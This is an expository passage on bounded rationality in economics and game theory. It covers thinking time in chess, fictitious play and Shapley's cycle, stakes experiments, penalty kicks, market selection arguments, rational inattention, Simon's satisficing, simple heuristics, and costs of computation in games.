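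One model explains why slower decisions are often worse. In it, a person gathers noisy evidence about the options and stops when it favours one of them strongly enough. If the evidence is clear, the person decides quickly and is usually right, so a long think suggests that the evidence was unclear. Thinking can still help. Among moves that took equally long, players with more time left on the clock found the best move more often.

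The same pattern appears in endgames with a known answer, where Anderson and colleagues found that amateurs who spent longer on a move blundered more often, even among players facing exactly the same position. A position can be hard for one player and easy for another, so no measure of the position alone can fully correct for difficulty.

Players seem to think longer when thinking helps more. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, studied more than 12 million online games and calculated how much a deep search improved on the best-looking move in each position. In ten-minute games, players spent about 6.7 seconds longer on a move when deep search would raise the chance of winning by 40 percentage points than when it would make no difference. Stronger players matched their time more closely to this benefit. This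 fits Alaoui and Penta's idea that people stop thinking when another step no longer seems worth the effort. But choosing between nearly equal moves can take a long time too. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) reports that strong players in fast online games thought longest when the best move was only about a tenth of a pawn better than the next best.

Response times are also a poor measure of depth of reasoning in games where players have to predict each other. Gill and Prowse had people play a guessing game repeatedly and compared each response time with how long that person usually took in similar situations. When people thought for longer than usual, they won less often, earned less and moved away from equilibrium. Cognitive ability had no effect on average response times, even though other experiments link it to higher levels of reasoning. Someone who takes a minute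 to guess 33 may have considered and rejected many steps of reasoning, or may have been trying to understand the rules.

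## Do experience, high stakes and markets restore the perfect-rationality prediction?

Most of the experiments described so far paid people small sums to play unfamiliar games. Defenders of the standard prediction reply that people learn what to expect from games they play often, and think harder when more is at stake. They also argue that markets drive out those who keep making mistakes.

### Learning from the opponent's record

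George Brown proposed the simplest model of learning, fictitious play, in 1951. A player counts how often the opponent has chosen each action so far, treats those frequencies as probabilities for the next round, and plays a best response to them. The player doesn't need to know the opponent's payoffs.

In the running game, Row plays Top when Left makes up more than a tenth of Column's past choices, and Column plays Left when Top makes up less than half of Row's. Suppose they play Top and Left in the first round, and that an indifferent player repeats their last action.

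| Rounds | Row plays | Column plays | Share of Top so far | Share of Left so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top | Left | 100% | 100% |
| 2–11 | Top | Right | 100% | 9% |
| 12–23 | Bottom | Right | 48% | 4% |
| 24–25 | Bottom | Left | 44% | 12% |
| 26–29 | Top | Left | 52% | 24% |
| 30–71 | Top | Right | 80% | 10% |
| 72–115 | Bottom | Right | 50% | 6% |
| 116–121 | Bottom | Left | 47% | 11% |
| 122–129 | Top | Left | 50% | 16% |
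| 130–211 | Top | Right | 70% | 10% |

The frequencies spiral slowly in towards the equilibrium values of 50% and 10%. After 60 rounds, about the length of Ochs's sessions, Top still makes up 77% of Row's choices. That figure depends on the starting point, but slow learning may explain part of the own-payoff effect.

The players' beliefs about any particular round can also stay badly wrong. Row plays Bottom in every round from 72 to 121. For the first 44 of those rounds, Column keeps playing Right and earns 1 instead of 2, because Row still hasn't played Bottom more often than Top over the full record. Anyone who looked only at the last few rounds would have noticed that Row was now playing Bottom every time.

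Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, lists the main classes of game in which the frequencies approach equilibrium. These include zero-sum games, as Julia Robinson proved in 1951; two-player games with two actions each, apart from some special cases with ties; and potential games, in which one common score rises whenever a player makes a change that benefits them. Moon proves that in some zero-sum games with a range of equilibria, the frequencies approach the range but never settle on one point in it.

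Even in zero-sum games, convergence can take a very long time. Distance from equilibrium can be measured by how much the two players could gain in total by best-responding to each other's record. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that this gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds, so that four times as many rounds would halve it. In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) disprove this by constructing, for every whole number k from 2 upwards, a game in which the gap shrinks only as fast as 1/t^(1/k). When k is 8, each player has 76 actions, and halving the gap takes 256 times as many rounds. They designed these games to be slow, so the result doesn't show that ordinary games converge this slowly.

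### Shapley's counterexample

In 1964 Lloyd Shapley showed that fictitious play can fail to converge. *On the convergence of fictitious play algorithm in repeated games* (2024) gives these payoffs for his game.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Middle | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Bottom | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

Row wants to match Column, and Column wants to be one step ahead of Row. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses each action a third of the time. If play starts at Top-Left, where Row wins, Column eventually moves to Centre and Row follows to Middle. Column then moves to Right and Row to Bottom, after which Column returns to Left and Row to Top.

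As the record grows, it takes longer to outweigh, so the players stay longer at each outcome. In the long run, each stay lasts about 1.47 times as long as the one before, and each full cycle about ten times as long. The latest stay therefore always makes up a large part of the record, and the frequencies keep swinging. In the running game the swings die out because each run takes up a shrinking share of the record.

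The players in Shapley's example do better than they would in equilibrium, because every round has a winner, whereas in equilibrium a third of rounds have none.

*Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) shows that such cycles don't depend on exact payoffs or on the details of fictitious play. If no player can gain by a move that leaves the cycle, the cycle is stable under a continuous-time form of fictitious play and under a smoother process in which players gradually shift towards actions that earn more than average. Cycles of four outcomes, like the one in the running game, are a special case in which the averages still reach equilibrium.

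### Guesses that fall without deeper reasoning

People usually do much better than these worst cases suggest. Crawford and colleagues conclude from theory and experiments that players with enough experience of similar games tend strongly to reach equilibrium.

Nagel had each group play four rounds of a guessing game and announced all the guesses after each round. In the four groups whose target was two-thirds of the average, the median guess was between 28 and 35 in the first round and between 3 and 10 in the fourth. When the target was half the average, more than half of the fourth-round guesses were below 1. When it was four-thirds of the average, guesses rose, and 68% of players chose 100 in the fourth round.

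Players guessed lower in later rounds because they started from the previous round's average, not because they reasoned through more steps. If we count steps from that average instead of from 50, the most common number in later rounds was still two. In the two-thirds game, the average guess was about 37 in the first round, then 24, 16 and 9. If every player had taken one step from the previous average, the later averages would have been about 24, 16 and 11.

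Nagel found that a simpler rule described how individual players changed their guesses better than deeper reasoning did. A player whose guess had been too high, relative to the average they started from, tended to guess further below the next average, and a player who had guessed too low tended to guess less far below it. About 73% of the changes by players who had won nothing followed this rule.

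Feedback in this game is public and pushes nearly everyone in the same direction. When feedback is noisier, as it is for buyers of companies of unknown value, players may learn almost nothing in twenty rounds. In repeated prisoner's dilemmas, cooperation can unravel so slowly that the experiment ends before the process is complete.

### Which equilibrium survives

Many games have several equilibria, and early choices can decide which one players learn. In *Deep and shallow thinking in the long run*, Nax and Newton (2022) ask whether the players' depth of reasoning also affects which one they learn.

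In the game from the discussion of cognitive hierarchies, Low always pays x and High pays 1 only if everyone chooses it. Suppose Alice and Bob play it as a pair with x = 0.6, and Alice has been playing High and Bob Low. In Nax and Newton's model, a level-1 player expects the other player to repeat their last action, and so switches to match it. A level-2 player expects the other to switch, and so stays put. If both are at level 2, they can go on miscoordinating indefinitely, each wrongly expecting the other to switch.

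Now suppose players sometimes make mistakes, and make costly ones less often. Someone who expects High and plays Low by mistake loses 0.4, while someone who expects Low and plays High loses 0.6, so mistakes lead towards Low more often than away from it. Nax and Newton prove that when mistakes are rare, players in the long run spend nearly all their time at the risk-dominant equilibrium, whatever their levels. In a two-action game like this one, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action does better against an opponent who is equally likely to play either action. Here both players choose Low and get 0.6 each, although they would each get 1 if both chose High.

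The long run may be very long because mistakes are rare. With logit choice and a precision of 20, a player who expects High chooses Low about once in 3,000 decisions, and a player who expects Low chooses High about once in 160,000. Experience can eventually make differences in reasoning irrelevant without making players' beliefs correct in the meantime or leading them to the equilibrium they prefer.

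### Paying a hundred times as much

If people err because thinking isn't worth the trouble, higher pay should reduce their errors. In the logit choice model, multiplying every payoff by 100 has the same effect as multiplying λ by 100, so someone who chose the worse of two options 40% of the time at the lower pay would practically never choose it at the higher pay.

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested the effect of pay on 1,236 students in Nairobi. Some could earn a bonus of $1.30 for a correct answer and others $130, more than the median student's monthly income. One question asked the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people answer 10 shillings, but the correct answer is 5. Other tasks involved judging probabilities, testing a logical rule, and estimating a quantity after seeing an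 irrelevant number.

Students spent about 40% longer on each question when the pay was higher. Their share of correct answers on bat-and-ball-type questions rose by about 10 percentage points, from 38%. In the other tasks, performance didn't improve significantly, and error rates at the high stakes ranged from 40% to 90%. A group of experimental economists and graduate-level students had predicted that performance would improve by about a quarter.

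Enke and colleagues suggest that the students mostly lacked the right way of looking at the problem, which extra effort doesn't easily supply. Someone who spends longer on the bat-and-ball problem can check that 10 is wrong, but more time may not help someone who doesn't know how to combine two probabilities. It might not help a bidder who has never thought about what winning reveals, either.

These tasks had no opponents, so the result doesn't carry over directly to games. Enke and colleagues cite several experiments in which higher stakes often led more people to play the equilibrium. In the running game, logit equilibrium predicts this too. With λ = 1, multiplying all payoffs by 20 reduces the predicted share of Top from 89% to 55%. Higher pay probably helps most when players already know how to compare their actions but do it carelessly.

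### Penalty kicks

Professional athletes combine high stakes with years of practice. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta's *Professionals Play Minimax* (2003) studied 1,417 penalty kicks in professional football. A penalty is a real-life game of matching pennies, because the ball reaches the goal so quickly that the goalkeeper must choose a side at about the same time as the kicker. Kickers also have a natural side, which is their left if they are right-footed. The table shows how often they scored.

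| | Keeper goes to kicker's natural side | Keeper goes to other side |
|---|---|---|
| Kick to natural side | 70% | 93% |
| Kick to other side | 95% | 58% |

In the equilibrium that makes each player indifferent, as in the running game, kickers choose their natural side 61% of the time and goalkeepers choose that side 58%. The actual figures were 60% and 58%. Palacios-Huerta also found that players' choices didn't depend on their previous ones, whereas people trying to be random in laboratories usually switch too often.

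Penalty kicks provide some of the best evidence for a mixed equilibrium outside the laboratory, but they are less conclusive about individual players. Suppose a player has taken 30 penalties, 18 to one side and 12 to the other, and his true scoring rate is 80% on both sides. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 15 percentage points between the two observed rates, so only a large departure from equilibrium would show up in one player's record.

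Kenneth Kovash and Steven Levitt looked for sports with more data, and in 2009 they reported on more than three million baseball pitches and 125,000 plays in American football. Pitchers threw too many fastballs, football teams passed too seldom, and both switched between options too often. Kovash and Levitt estimated that correcting these mistakes could win a baseball team up to two more games a year.

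It is also unclear whether professionals can use the skill in other games. In 2008 Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported that Spanish footballers played close to equilibrium in a card game with the same structure as a penalty. John Wooders reanalysed their data and found that players who chose a card too often in the first half tended to choose it too seldom in the second, so their overall frequencies were closer to equilibrium than their play within each half. Levitt, John List and David Reiley tested American footballers, poker players and bridge players in the laboratory and found no such skill. Their results and those for chess players in the centipede game suggest that experts' behaviour depends heavily on the setting.

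### Does competition remove those who don't maximise?

Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that economists don't need to assume that anyone maximises to predict which firms will survive. Firms that happen to make profits grow and others imitate them, while firms that make losses close. Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that firms behave as if they maximised profits, because those that don't will not last. He compared them to an expert billiards player, who plays as if he knew the physics of the table.

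In games, though, a player's choice also affects rivals, so the most profitable firm need not be a maximiser, as Mark Schaffer pointed out in 1989. Suppose two firms have no costs and sell at a price of 12 minus their total output. In equilibrium each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one firm instead makes 6 units whatever its rival does, the other's best response is to make 3, which gives a price of 3. The first firm then earns 18 and the maximiser earns 9, so investors who close the less profitable firm would close the maximiser.

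Competition also can't remove poor reasoning that leads to good choices. Nax and Newton quote Dale Stahl's remark that "being right is just as good as being smart". They also cite Yuval Heller's 2015 paper, which shows that evolution can work against players who see the end of a repeated prisoner's dilemma far in advance, because two such players can't sustain cooperation for long.

The as-if argument is strongest where people make the same decision often, their profits depend little on what rivals expect, and bad results quickly put them out of business. It doesn't apply to someone who sells one house in a lifetime.

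### Traders who bid at random

A market may also work well while its traders remain irrational. According to Ladley, Gary Becker had earlier deduced that some features of markets come from the market mechanism rather than from individual rationality. Gode and Sunder (1993) tested this idea with computer simulations of a continuous double auction, in which buyers and sellers announce prices at any time and trade as soon as a bid meets an asking price. Their simulated traders named random prices, but buyers could not pay more than an item was worth to them and sellers could not accept less than their costs. These traders achieved close to 100% of the possible gains from trade.

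A small market shows how the ban on losses helps. Two buyers value an item at 10 and 6, and two sellers have costs of 2 and 8. The best outcome is a single trade between the buyer at 10 and the seller at 2, for a gain of 8. If either of them trades with someone else first, the remaining buyer and seller can still trade, and the total gain is 4 + 2 = 6. So once all profitable trades have happened, the market yields at least 75% of the possible gains. The buyer at 10 and the seller at 2 also have the widest range of acceptable prices, so they are likely to trade first.

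Gjerstad and Shachat object in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* that the ban on trading at a loss already assumes some rationality in the traders. Gode and Sunder treated it as a budget limit that the market imposes, but real markets have no record of what an item is worth to each buyer and don't stop people from bringing more money than that. When Gode and Sunder removed the ban, the traders no longer reached efficient outcomes.

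Prices also did not settle in the simulations, where their typical standard deviation was 8.53, compared with 1.70 in comparable markets with people. When simulated traders learned from past bids which prices others would accept, the figure was 1.74. *Zero is Not Enough* also reports that random traders with a simple form of learning behave much more like people.

The efficiency result also depends on the trading rules. Gode and Sunder's market cleared all outstanding offers after each trade, and everyone then drew new random prices. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* shows that when old offers stay in place, avoiding losses is no longer enough for efficiency, and learning helps a great deal. A well-designed market can therefore make up for much of its traders' lack of rationality, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that they need none.

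### How a few naive players change everyone's choices

Markets could also correct mistakes if rational traders exploited them. John Haltiwanger and Michael Waldman showed in 1985 that whether this happens depends on how people's actions affect one another. Actions are strategic complements if a player wants to do more when others do more, and strategic substitutes if the player wants to do less.

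Suppose many sellers each want to charge 2 plus 0.8 times the average price. Their prices are complements, and in equilibrium everyone charges 10. The government then halves the money supply, so each seller now wants to charge 1 plus 0.8 times the average, and the new equilibrium price is 5. But 20% of the sellers are naive and go on charging 10. The other 80% know this and best-respond, so their price x satisfies

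x = 1 + 0.8(0.2 × 10 + 0.8x)

which gives x = 7.22. The average price is 7.78, so it has fallen less than halfway to 5, although four sellers in five are fully rational. Rational sellers don't want to be much cheaper than everyone else, so they partly copy the others' error.

For substitutes, suppose instead that each seller wants to charge 18 minus 0.8 times the average before the change, and 9 minus 0.8 times the average afterwards. The equilibrium price again falls from 10 to 5. With the same 20% of naive sellers, the rational ones solve

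x = 9 − 0.8(0.2 × 10 + 0.8x)

and charge 4.51. The average price is 5.61, so almost 90% of the adjustment takes place. Rational sellers charge less than 5 because others charge too much, which cancels part of the error.

If the rational sellers had wrongly thought everyone else was rational, they would have charged 5, and the average would have been 6 in both cases. Their knowledge of the naive sellers therefore moves the average away from equilibrium when prices are complements and towards it when they are substitutes.

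The guessing game has the first structure, which is why a game theorist who expects others to guess high shouldn't guess 0. Games in which firms decide whether to enter a small market have the second structure, because each firm wants to enter only if few others do. Crawford and colleagues report that people in experiments with these games entered about as often as equilibrium predicts, a result the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called "magic".

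Colin Camerer and Ernst Fehr (2006) used this distinction in *When Does "Economic Man" Dominate Social Behavior?* to explain why a minority of rational people sometimes determines a group's outcome and a minority of irrational people sometimes does.

Fehr and Jean-Robert Tyran tested it in experiments where small groups of sellers set prices for many rounds. Partway through, the experimenters announced a cut in the money supply that lowered the equilibrium price. In a 2001 study, where prices were complements, sellers adjusted almost at once if they saw their payoffs in real terms and faced computers that responded in a known way. They adjusted most slowly if they saw payoffs in money terms and faced other people. Many were probably slow because they expected others to be slow.

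In 2008, Fehr and Tyran compared the two structures. Prices reached the new equilibrium very quickly when they were substitutes and very slowly when they were complements. Under substitutes, sellers said they expected prices to reach the new equilibrium, while under complements they expected prices to stay close to those of recent rounds, and so kept them there.

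## Is bounded rationality just optimisation with a cost of thinking?

Since neither experience nor markets reliably remove people's mistakes, economists need a theory of how limited people choose, but they disagree about which kind. Many still assume that people maximise, and add the cost of searching, paying attention or computing. The economist Kenneth Arrow wrote that boundedly rational procedures are "fully optimal procedures when one takes account of the cost of computation". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most researchers accept some version of this view. Herbert Simon, and later the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, thought that people follow procedures that don't maximise anything, and that these often work well. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) attributes a similar distinction to Roy Radner, who separated models that add costs to standard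 optimisation from those that depart from it further.

### When to stop waiting for a better offer

George Stigler's 1961 work on searching for low prices helped popularise the cost view. The same reasoning applies to someone selling a house. Suppose she gets one offer a day, equally likely to be anything from $100,000 to $200,000, and must accept or refuse it before the next arrives. Each day of waiting costs her $2,000.

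Let r be the lowest offer she should accept, in thousands of dollars. At exactly r, selling now and waiting another day must be equally good. The chance that the next offer is above r is (200 − r)/100, and such an offer exceeds r by (200 − r)/2 on average. The expected gain from waiting is the product of these, so

(200 − r)²/200 = 2

which gives r = 180. She waits five days on average, sells for about $190,000 and spends $10,000 on waiting. If waiting cost $8,000 a day, she should accept anything above $160,000.

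In 1955 Simon worked out the version with a deadline. On the last day the seller must take whatever she is offered, which is worth $150,000 on average. She should therefore refuse any offer below $150,000 the day before, any offer below $162,500 the day before that, and so on back to the first day.

### Paying for information

People also have to decide what to look at. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, assumed that only a limited amount of information can pass from what people observe to what they do. Later models often let people take in as much information as they like, but subtract a fixed amount from their payoff for each unit. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, stress that people in these models choose what to learn about as well as how much to learn.

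The models usually measure uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ Pₖ log Pₖ, where Pₖ is the probability of the kth possibility. Entropy is zero for someone who is certain and highest when all possibilities seem equally likely. Information costs κ times the average fall in entropy, and that fall is proportional to the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to get the information.

Suppose one of two options is worth 10 points and the other nothing, the chooser thinks each is equally likely to be the good one, and κ is 5. Guessing earns 5 points on average. Finding out for certain costs 5 × log 2, or 3.5 points, and leaves 6.5. Learning enough to be right 88% of the time costs 1.6 points and leaves 7.2 on average, the most any plan can achieve. The chooser is wrong 12% of the time because avoiding those mistakes would cost more than it gained.

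The 88% comes from a general result by Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*. Let Pᵢ(v) be the probability of choosing option i when the true payoffs are v, and let pᵢ be the average of that probability over all the payoffs the chooser thought possible. Choosing option i slightly more often adds vᵢ to the expected payoff and κ log(Pᵢ(v)/pᵢ) to the cost of information. Under the best plan, the difference between the two must be the same for every option the person might choose, since otherwise shifting some probability would help. Solving for the probabilities gives

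Pᵢ(v) = pᵢ exp(vᵢ/κ) / Σ pⱼ exp(vⱼ/κ)

If the options look alike beforehand, all the pᵢ are equal and cancel out, leaving the logit formula from quantal response equilibrium with precision λ = 1/κ.

The new formula also avoids an odd prediction of the old one. Suppose a commuter takes the train half the time and a red bus half the time, and the company adds a blue bus that is equally fast. The ordinary logit formula divides the trips equally among the three, so the commuter now takes a bus two thirds of the time. Matějka and McKay show that a rationally inattentive commuter who knows the buses are equivalent will ignore one of them and still take the train half the time.

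The exact logit form depends on measuring information by entropy. Maćkowiak and colleagues note that with other costs people still make random mistakes, and fewer when more is at stake, but the mistakes don't follow the logit pattern. The plain formula also requires options that look alike at first. In the running game, Row can see at once that only Top offers a 10, so this derivation doesn't strictly justify the plain formula for Row.

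Higher stakes should make errors rarer. In the two-option example, raising the prize from 10 points to 100 would cut the error rate from 12% to almost zero. But when Enke and colleagues paid students in Nairobi a hundred times as much, performance improved significantly on only one type of task. On the others, the cost of effort can't have been the students' main obstacle.

### The best procedure for a limited mind

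Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply the cost view to the mental procedures behind choices. They ask which of the procedures a human brain can carry out has the highest expected utility after subtracting the cost of the time and mental effort it uses.

Their approach could explain why people who repeatedly choose between two uncertain options tend to choose each about as often as it wins. Suppose option A wins a prize 70% of the time and option B wins it 30% of the time. Always choosing A would win 70% of the prizes. A person who instead recalls or imagines examples and goes with the majority chooses A 70% of the time with one example and 78% with three. The share of prizes they win rises from 50% with no examples to 58% with one and 61% with three. If each example costs between about 2% and 8% of the prize, it is best to use only one.

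The approach has a weakness as a test of rationality. Researchers guess which operations the mind can perform and how much effort each takes, derive the best procedure, compare it with behaviour, and revise their guesses if the two don't match. A researcher who revises often enough could make almost any behaviour look optimal. For example, Lieder and Griffiths don't count applying Bayes' theorem among the mind's elementary operations. If they are right, that might explain why the students in Nairobi got probability questions wrong even at high pay. The explanation is plausible, but it needs evidence other than the mistakes themselves. Oprea's experiments supply such evidence for simple rules by measuring what people would pay to avoid carrying them out.

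Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, and present their approach mainly as a way of building models. They also cite a finding that people collect more evidence than is optimal before making simple perceptual judgements.

### Simon's satisficing

The rational house seller accepts the first offer above $180,000. The person Simon described in 1955 behaves similarly but gets there differently.

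1. They sort outcomes into satisfactory, with a payoff of 1, and unsatisfactory, with a payoff of 0. The dividing line is their aspiration level, which for one of Simon's house sellers was $15,000.
2. They examine options one at a time.
3. They take the first satisfactory one and stop, without asking whether a better one exists.
4. If satisfactory options are easy to find, they raise the aspiration level. If not, they lower it, or look for kinds of options they had not considered.

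An obvious objection is that anyone would rather sell for $25,000 than $16,000, though both are satisfactory. Simon answered that a seller often doesn't have both offers at once.

The rational seller had to know the cost of waiting and the chances of every possible offer to calculate her cut-off. Simon's seller starts with a high price, watches what people offer and adjusts. With the same offers and waiting costs as before, a seller who settles on a minimum of $170,000 ends up with about $178,300 on average after paying for the wait, $1,700 less than the best possible. But one who insists on at least $199,000 waits 100 days on average, which costs $200,000, more than the house sells for. A satisficer can therefore do well without calculating, provided the aspiration level falls when it is far too high.

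Satisficing also works when people can't put their goals on a single scale. Someone comparing jobs may care about salary, climate and pleasant work without knowing how much salary a better climate is worth. They would need to know that trade-off to maximise, but they can satisfice by setting a minimum for each goal. Reinhard Selten later developed this into a theory in which people adjust several aspiration levels separately.

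In games, satisficers can do better than maximisers. Take the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the earlier dollar payoffs. Suppose each player wants at least the $2 a round that mutual cooperation pays, repeats any action that earns it and otherwise switches. If both defect, both switch to cooperation and stay there. If only one defects, the other switches to defection, and after one round of mutual defection both cooperate. But against someone who always defects, this player alternates between earning $0 and $1 until their aspiration level falls to $1, and then always defects too.

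Simon accepted that one could define an optimal amount of search if its costs were measurable. He objected to treating bounded rationality this way because people generally don't know these costs and have no set of weights for comparing their goals.

### Good results and good procedures

Simon later distinguished substantive rationality, which concerns the result of a choice, from procedural rationality, which concerns how someone arrives at it. In the running game, a Row player who flips a coin without reading the payoff table plays Top half the time, as in the Nash equilibrium. A Row player who studies a misleading record of past games and carefully best-responds to it reasons better, but may play Top every time, which is further from equilibrium.

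The cost view usually predicts what people choose. Many economists follow Milton Friedman in asking only whether people behave as if they were optimising. Simon wanted to know what people examine, when they stop and how they combine what they have learned. Two theories that predict the same choices can describe these steps differently, which matters to anyone who wants to help people choose better or predict what they will do when time is short.

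### When a simple rule beats a complicated one

On the cost view, a simple rule is a compromise that gives up a little accuracy but saves a lot of thinking. Gigerenzer and his colleagues argue that a simple rule can also be more accurate. They call a rule ecologically rational if it suits the environment in which people use it.

One of their best-known rules is Take-the-Best. To judge which of two cities is larger, a person checks clues such as whether each city has a team in the top football league. They take the clues in order of reliability, stop at the first one that separates the cities, and choose the city it favours. In tests on many data sets, this rule predicted new cases better than linear regression, a standard statistical method, particularly when there were few examples to learn from.

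Prediction errors have two avoidable sources, bias and variance. A rule is biased if it is wrong on average because it leaves out something real. It has high variance if its predictions change a lot with the examples it learned from. The average squared error is the square of the bias, plus the variance, plus noise that no rule can predict.

Suppose two shops have true average sales of 52 and 48 units a day, and daily sales vary with a standard deviation of 10. A manager can estimate each shop's average from its own record, or use the combined average for both.

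| Days of data per shop | Error from separate averages | Error from combined average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25.0 | 16.5 |
| 12 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| 13 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 4.5 |

The combined average has a bias of 2 units, which adds 4 to its expected squared error, but its variance is half as large. It is therefore more accurate with up to 12 days of data, even if the extra arithmetic takes the manager no effort.

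A defender of optimisation can reply that neither rule is the best possible, since with four days of data, adding about a quarter of the shop's own deviation to the combined average reduces the error to 15.5. But to find that weight, the manager needs to know how different the shops are, which is what she is trying to find out. A maximiser with accurate prior beliefs would beat the simple rule, but someone without them might not.

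Take-the-Best also requires more than it appears to, because the person must already know which clues are most reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that machine-learning methods that were not in the original contests did just as well as Take-the-Best.

In games, ignoring information can also help because other players react to what a player knows. In the earlier example of buying a company, the buyer's best bid is 0 because only the owner knows the company's value. If the owner didn't know it either, a sale at 60 would bring the owner an average profit of 10 and the buyer 15, so the owner loses by being informed. In single-person decisions, free information can't lower the expected payoff of a maximiser who has definite probabilities.

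### Deciding how long to think

The cost view has its own problem, because working out how much to think also takes thought. Leonard Savage, who gave the example of betting on a remote digit of π, wondered whether his theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He was "inclined to believe but unable to demonstrate" that trying to do so would lead to paradox.

Suppose the house seller would otherwise have guessed a cut-off of $170,000, and that calculating the right one would delay the sale by a day. The calculation would gain her about $1,700 and cost $2,000, so she shouldn't do it. But she can't know this without doing the calculation. She could first estimate whether it is worthwhile, but the estimate takes time too, and she would have to decide whether to make it. Supply Side Liberal's *Cognitive Economics* credits the economist John Conlisk with emphasising this infinite regress in 1996,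 and adds that deciding how long to think is almost always harder than the original decision.

Barton Lipman responded in 1991 by asking when a theorist can treat the whole chain of decisions about decisions as a single choice from a set that already contains every way of deciding how to decide. This can make the theory consistent, but the chooser then faces a larger problem than the one they couldn't solve.

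Another reply is that the chooser never faces the regress. Lieder and Griffiths propose that evolution, learning and childhood development have already found good procedures, which people only need to use. They admit that these processes are limited too, so people may need rules of thumb for choosing rules of thumb. The reply is strongest for familiar decisions and weakest for the unfamiliar games in which experimenters most often see people depart from equilibrium.

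Economists can therefore still use costs of thinking to predict behaviour, despite the regress. But nobody can optimise at every level, so at some point a person has to act without having calculated whether to think further. Simon's theory describes what they do then. He also thought the two approaches were compatible, since a person might adjust an aspiration level rationally.

### When randomising costs more than choosing

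Costs of thinking can leave a game with no equilibrium. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) lets each player choose a computer program to play for them and subtracts the cost of running it from the payoff. In one of its examples, two people play rock-paper-scissors for 1 point if they win and −1 if they lose. A program that always plays the same move costs 1 point, and one that randomises costs 2.

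Without these costs, each player in equilibrium chooses each option a third of the time, but adding them leaves the game with no equilibrium. Whatever the opponent does, some fixed choice earns at least as much as randomising before costs, and its cost is one point lower, so neither player would randomise in equilibrium. But if both players make fixed choices, at least one of them could win by switching.

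The same argument applies to the running game if randomising lowers a player's payoff slightly, say by 0.05, compared with a fixed choice. Row mixing equally and Column playing Left 10% of the time is still an approximate equilibrium, because neither could gain more than 0.05 by switching.

A direct penalty for randomising isn't necessary. Suppose players can toss fair coins but are penalised for any computation beyond some large limit. A program that uses at most T tosses can only produce probabilities that are whole-number multiples of 1/2ᵀ, which excludes one third and one tenth. Row can choose Top exactly half the time with a single toss, but Column can only come very close to choosing Left one time in ten.

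The equilibrium can be restored in a large population where a third of the players always play rock, a third always paper and a third always scissors. Nobody then has to randomise, and a player who meets a random opponent can't do better by changing. This matches Aumann and Brandenburger's interpretation of a mixed strategy as uncertainty about what the other player will do. The example is therefore most troublesome when the same two people meet repeatedly and can learn each other's habits.

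Halpern and Pass assign no cost to finding the best program, which they consider reasonable when players have enough experience. They concede that, by assigning high enough costs to every other strategy, a theorist can "explain" any strategy a computer could carry out. A cost model is informative only if the theorist limits the costs in advance.

### Judging the program instead of the act

The artificial intelligence researchers Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian published an influential account of bounded optimality in 1995. A program is bounded-optimal for a particular machine if no other program the machine can run would do better overall. Unlike perfect rationality, this standard is always attainable, because it only compares programs the machine can run.

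Another example from Halpern and Pass shows the difference between a good program and a good act. A player sees a random odd number with about thirty digits and can either say whether it is prime, winning 2 points if right and losing 1,000 if wrong, or pass and receive 1 point. Checking takes too long to be worthwhile. About 3% of odd numbers of this size are prime, so always answering "not prime" would lose about 27 points on average. The best program passes every time, even though the correct answer would earn more for any given number.

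Now suppose the number is prime. Answering "prime" would have earned 2 points instead of 1 with no calculation, so the player's act, judged on its own, was not the best one available. But a program that always said "prime" would lose badly on other numbers, and the player can't tell whether this number is prime without a lot of calculation.

Judging programs also avoids the regress, because whoever designs the program does the optimising. This suits engineering better than theories of human choice, where there is no designer and evolution or learning must do the optimising. In games, the best program also depends on the programs other players use. Neyman's players are bounded-optimal in this sense because each chooses the best small machine against the other's, but his theory doesn't explain how they find those machines.

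### Is falling short of perfect rationality a fault?

Robert Aumann gave five arguments for bounded rationality in 1997. Most people don't deliberately maximise, even in simple decisions. They often couldn't find the best option even if they tried. In experiments, they violate the basic assumptions of rational decision theory, and their behaviour doesn't match the theory's conclusions. Some of those conclusions also seem unreasonable in themselves.

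The first four arguments concern what people do, so someone can accept them all and still regard perfect rationality as the ideal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this ideal to arithmetic. The axioms of arithmetic determine which sums are correct, but nobody teaches arithmetic by reciting them to children or expects children never to make mistakes. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane (2012) and Jason Konek (2023) also keep the ideal, but they measure how inconsistent someone's probabilities are, so a person can be more or less rational.

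Others doubt that falling short of the ideal is always a shortcoming. Savage thought some departures from his theory "even laudable", such as not computing the digit of π. The encyclopedia adds that processing information always uses energy, so no physical agent could have unlimited computation. If people can be blamed only for what they could have avoided, they can't be blamed merely for falling short of the ideal.

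Hal Arkes, Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig (2016) go further and argue against using consistency as the standard at all. Someone can have consistent beliefs that are badly wrong, like a Column player who is certain that Row will play Bottom and keeps losing. Gigerenzer's group prefers to ask how accurate a person's judgements are. The encyclopedia objects that the group's own rules rely on consistency, because Take-the-Best requires a consistent ranking of clues. It recommends that anyone who calls a person irrational say what they are judging and by which standard.

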